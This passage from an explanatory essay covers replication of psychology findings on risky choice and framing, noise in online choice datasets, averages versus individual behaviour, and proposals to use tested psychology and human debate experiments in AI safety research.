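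Choices between gambles seem to vary much less. In IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), Cathleen O'Grady describes how Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions behind prospect theory to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. O'Grady reports that people answered nearly every question the same way as participants in the 1970s, although many of the results were more moderate. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* also found that it mostly made no difference whether participants were American.

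These results support using prospect theory outside the West, but they don't fully answer Henrich's objection. People in 19 countries who complete a questionnaire about money may have more in common with each other than with people who seldom use money or written tests. Developers still have to check whether a particular finding has held up among people like their intended users.

### From one set of gambles to another

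Results can also depend on how researchers collect them. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* cites an analysis of several large projects in which differences in procedure affected results much more than differences between populations did.

In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks on different collections of people's choices between gambles, including choices13k, which came from online workers, and a smaller set from a laboratory. They then tested each network on the other collections. The networks often predicted choices well in the kind of data they were trained on but poorly in the rest.

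The researchers traced much of the problem to gambles where one option was clearly better, offering at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. People in the laboratory nearly always chose the better option, while choices in choices13k were closer to an even split. The most likely explanation is that the online workers' choices were noisier, perhaps because some paid little attention.

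Suppose 96% of attentive people choose the better of two gambles, but a fifth of online workers click at random. The share choosing it online is then 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 87%. A network trained on the online data would predict 87% and be wrong by 9 points for attentive people in a laboratory. Collecting ten times as many online choices would make the 87% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error, because a fifth of the new workers would also click at random.

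Thomas and colleagues added a simple model of noise to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combination predicted the choices13k dataset better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset.

Their result also affects how to interpret theories discovered with machine learning. Peterson and colleagues' "mixture of theories", fitted to choices13k, assumes that people choose a clearly worse gamble a fixed share of the time. That share may partly measure inattention among online workers rather than how people think about risk. Reward models for chatbots could have a similar problem if developers fit them to ratings made in a hurry and then use them for people who read every answer carefully.

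### Averages and individuals

An average can be accurate and still describe few people. In the smaller framing effect, for example, 56% of people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as gains, and 44% do when they are described as losses. In most such experiments, each person sees only one version, so the results don't show how many people would change their answer. Both groups below fit these percentages.

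| How people respond | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the certain option under both descriptions | 44% | 24% |
| Choose the gamble under both descriptions | 44% | 24% |
| Prefer certainty for gains and the gamble for losses | 12% | 32% |
| Prefer the gamble for gains and certainty for losses | 0% | 20% |

In the first group, only 12 people in 100 show the framing effect. In the second, 32 show it, but another 20 show the opposite effect. An assistant that corrected everyone's answers for the average effect would be wrong about most people in both groups. Testing more people in the same way would measure the 12-point gap more precisely but could not tell the two groups apart.

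Researchers can learn more by giving each person both versions, although people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent. If the behaviour changes from day to day, researchers need to measure the same person many times. In 2018 Aaron Fisher and colleagues compared groups with individuals in six such studies. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. A system that learned from a single survey of many people would therefore tend to underestimate how much one person changes.

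A record of a user's earlier choices can help. Much of Centaur's advantage on gambles came from using such a record. But a new user has no record, so an assistant has to start from an average across people and should rely on it less as it learns about the user.

### Proposals for a tested psychology of values

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, proposed replicating the psychology and neuroscience findings that AI designers might use to model human values. They thought that a system that started with an accurate picture of these values could learn from fewer examples, and so do less harm while learning. The claim about needing fewer examples fits Bourgin and colleagues' finding that a good theory helps a network when data is scarce.

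Nobody can replicate everything, so Sarma and colleagues wanted to begin with "linchpin" results, on which many other conclusions depend. Their first candidates were findings behind theories of emotion. They accepted that some disputes need debate rather than replication. The argument over facial expressions is an example, because the two sides draw different conclusions from the same results.

Davis-Stober and colleagues discuss another limit of replication, which is that repeating an experiment exactly can confirm an effect without revealing its cause. In the 1990s, researchers reported that listening to Mozart improved people's spatial reasoning. Later work found a much smaller effect, which came from the listeners' livelier mood and did not require music. Someone designing a study app would need to know the cause, since otherwise the app might play Mozart to people it makes sleepy.

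In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay reported setting up an online project to collect suggestions for studies to replicate. Larger efforts such as SCORE have since tested many more findings, but SCORE sampled papers from well-known journals instead of choosing those that matter most to AI. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE also examined whether people and machines can predict which findings will replicate. Good predictions could help AI developers decide which findings to test first.

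The AI researcher Kaj Sotala has argued that AI safety neglects psychology. He notes that advice for newcomers recommends mathematics and computer science but rarely mentions the study of minds. Sotala thinks psychologists could help define human values and explain how people's concepts adapt as they learn more about the world. A careers adviser replied that most people entering the field would gain more from studying machine learning. Both could be right, because the field may need only some of its newcomers to be psychologists.

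In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at the AI company OpenAI, called for social scientists to run AI safety experiments with people. They were particularly interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Whether debate leads to the truth depends on how well people judge arguments. Irving and Askell suggested having people play all three roles, so that researchers could study the question before AI systems could argue well enough to debate.

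Researchers have since done this, with mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for two competing answers did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people hold longer debates about stories the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time.

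These experiments closely follow Irving and Askell's proposal, but they address a narrower problem than Sarma and colleagues did. They test whether people can find the correct answer to a question, and many questions about values have no correct answer.

### Learning about people without a theory

If so many psychological findings are uncertain, perhaps machines should learn about people directly from data. A network trained on people's choices doesn't depend on whether published effects are exaggerated. With enough data, Bourgin and colleagues' network no longer benefited from starting with a theory. Centaur goes further. Without a theory of how people choose, it predicted their choices in several unfamiliar experiments better than the model it was built from.

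But Bourgin and colleagues tested their network on gambles from the same collection, with the same kind of online workers. Thomas and colleagues' results show that a network that does well on such a test may not predict well in other settings. In the example above, assuming that a fifth of people in the new setting click at random would correct the predictions for every gamble. A network without this assumption would need new data from that setting to make the same correction.

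The assumption doesn't have to come from a general theory of the mind, and it can be wrong. For example, if the online workers were confused rather than inattentive, they might make more mistakes on complicated gambles than on simple ones, so adding the same amount of guessing to every gamble would not fit their choices. Researchers could check this with a modest number of choices from the new setting.

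Researchers would miss the problem if they tested the network only on a random part of the original data, because that part would contain the same share of random clicks and the network would look accurate. To find out whether it has learned about people in general, they need to test it on a whole held-out dataset that other researchers collected from different people in a different way.
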